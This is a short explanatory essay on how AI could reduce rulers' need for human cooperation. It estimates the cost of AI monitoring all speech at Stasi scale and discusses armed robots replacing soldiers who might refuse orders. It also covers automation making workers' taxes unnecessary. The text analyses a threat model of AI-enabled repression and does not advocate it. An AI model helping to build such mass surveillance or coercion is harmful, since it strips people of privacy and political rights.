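Rulers have always needed many people to help them rule. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a large network of informers to watch 16.4 million people. If each person spoke 16,000 words a day, an AI model would have to read about 260 billion words, or roughly 350 billion tokens, a day to check everything they said. At $1.40 per million tokens, that would cost about $490,000 a day, or $180 million a year, which is less than $2,000 a year for each Stasi employee.

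The calculation leaves out the cost of recording and transcribing the speech. The model would make mistakes, and somebody would still have to act on its reports. But unlike a human listener, it would not get bored or warn a friend, and its owner would need only a small staff to run it.

Arresting people and suppressing protests takes force. A repressive ruler could use more capable armed robots to replace some of the soldiers and police who might refuse to do this. Machines' physical strength would therefore be useful to such a ruler, though an AI on a rented server hardly needs it.

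Rulers also need their people's labour. Workers can strike, and a government that lives on their taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If machines did most of the work, the machines' owners might need neither the workers nor their taxes. Some political scientists think oil has had a similar effect, because governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily deny them political rights. Others dispute how strong this effect is.

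Other dangerous technologies can't replace people's cooperation to the extent that AI could. Nuclear weapons let a few leaders destroy cities, but those leaders still need many people to govern a country, including people to read letters, collect taxes and run factories. AI could reduce that number, although in 2026 no government could replace more than a small part of its police, army or workforce with machines.
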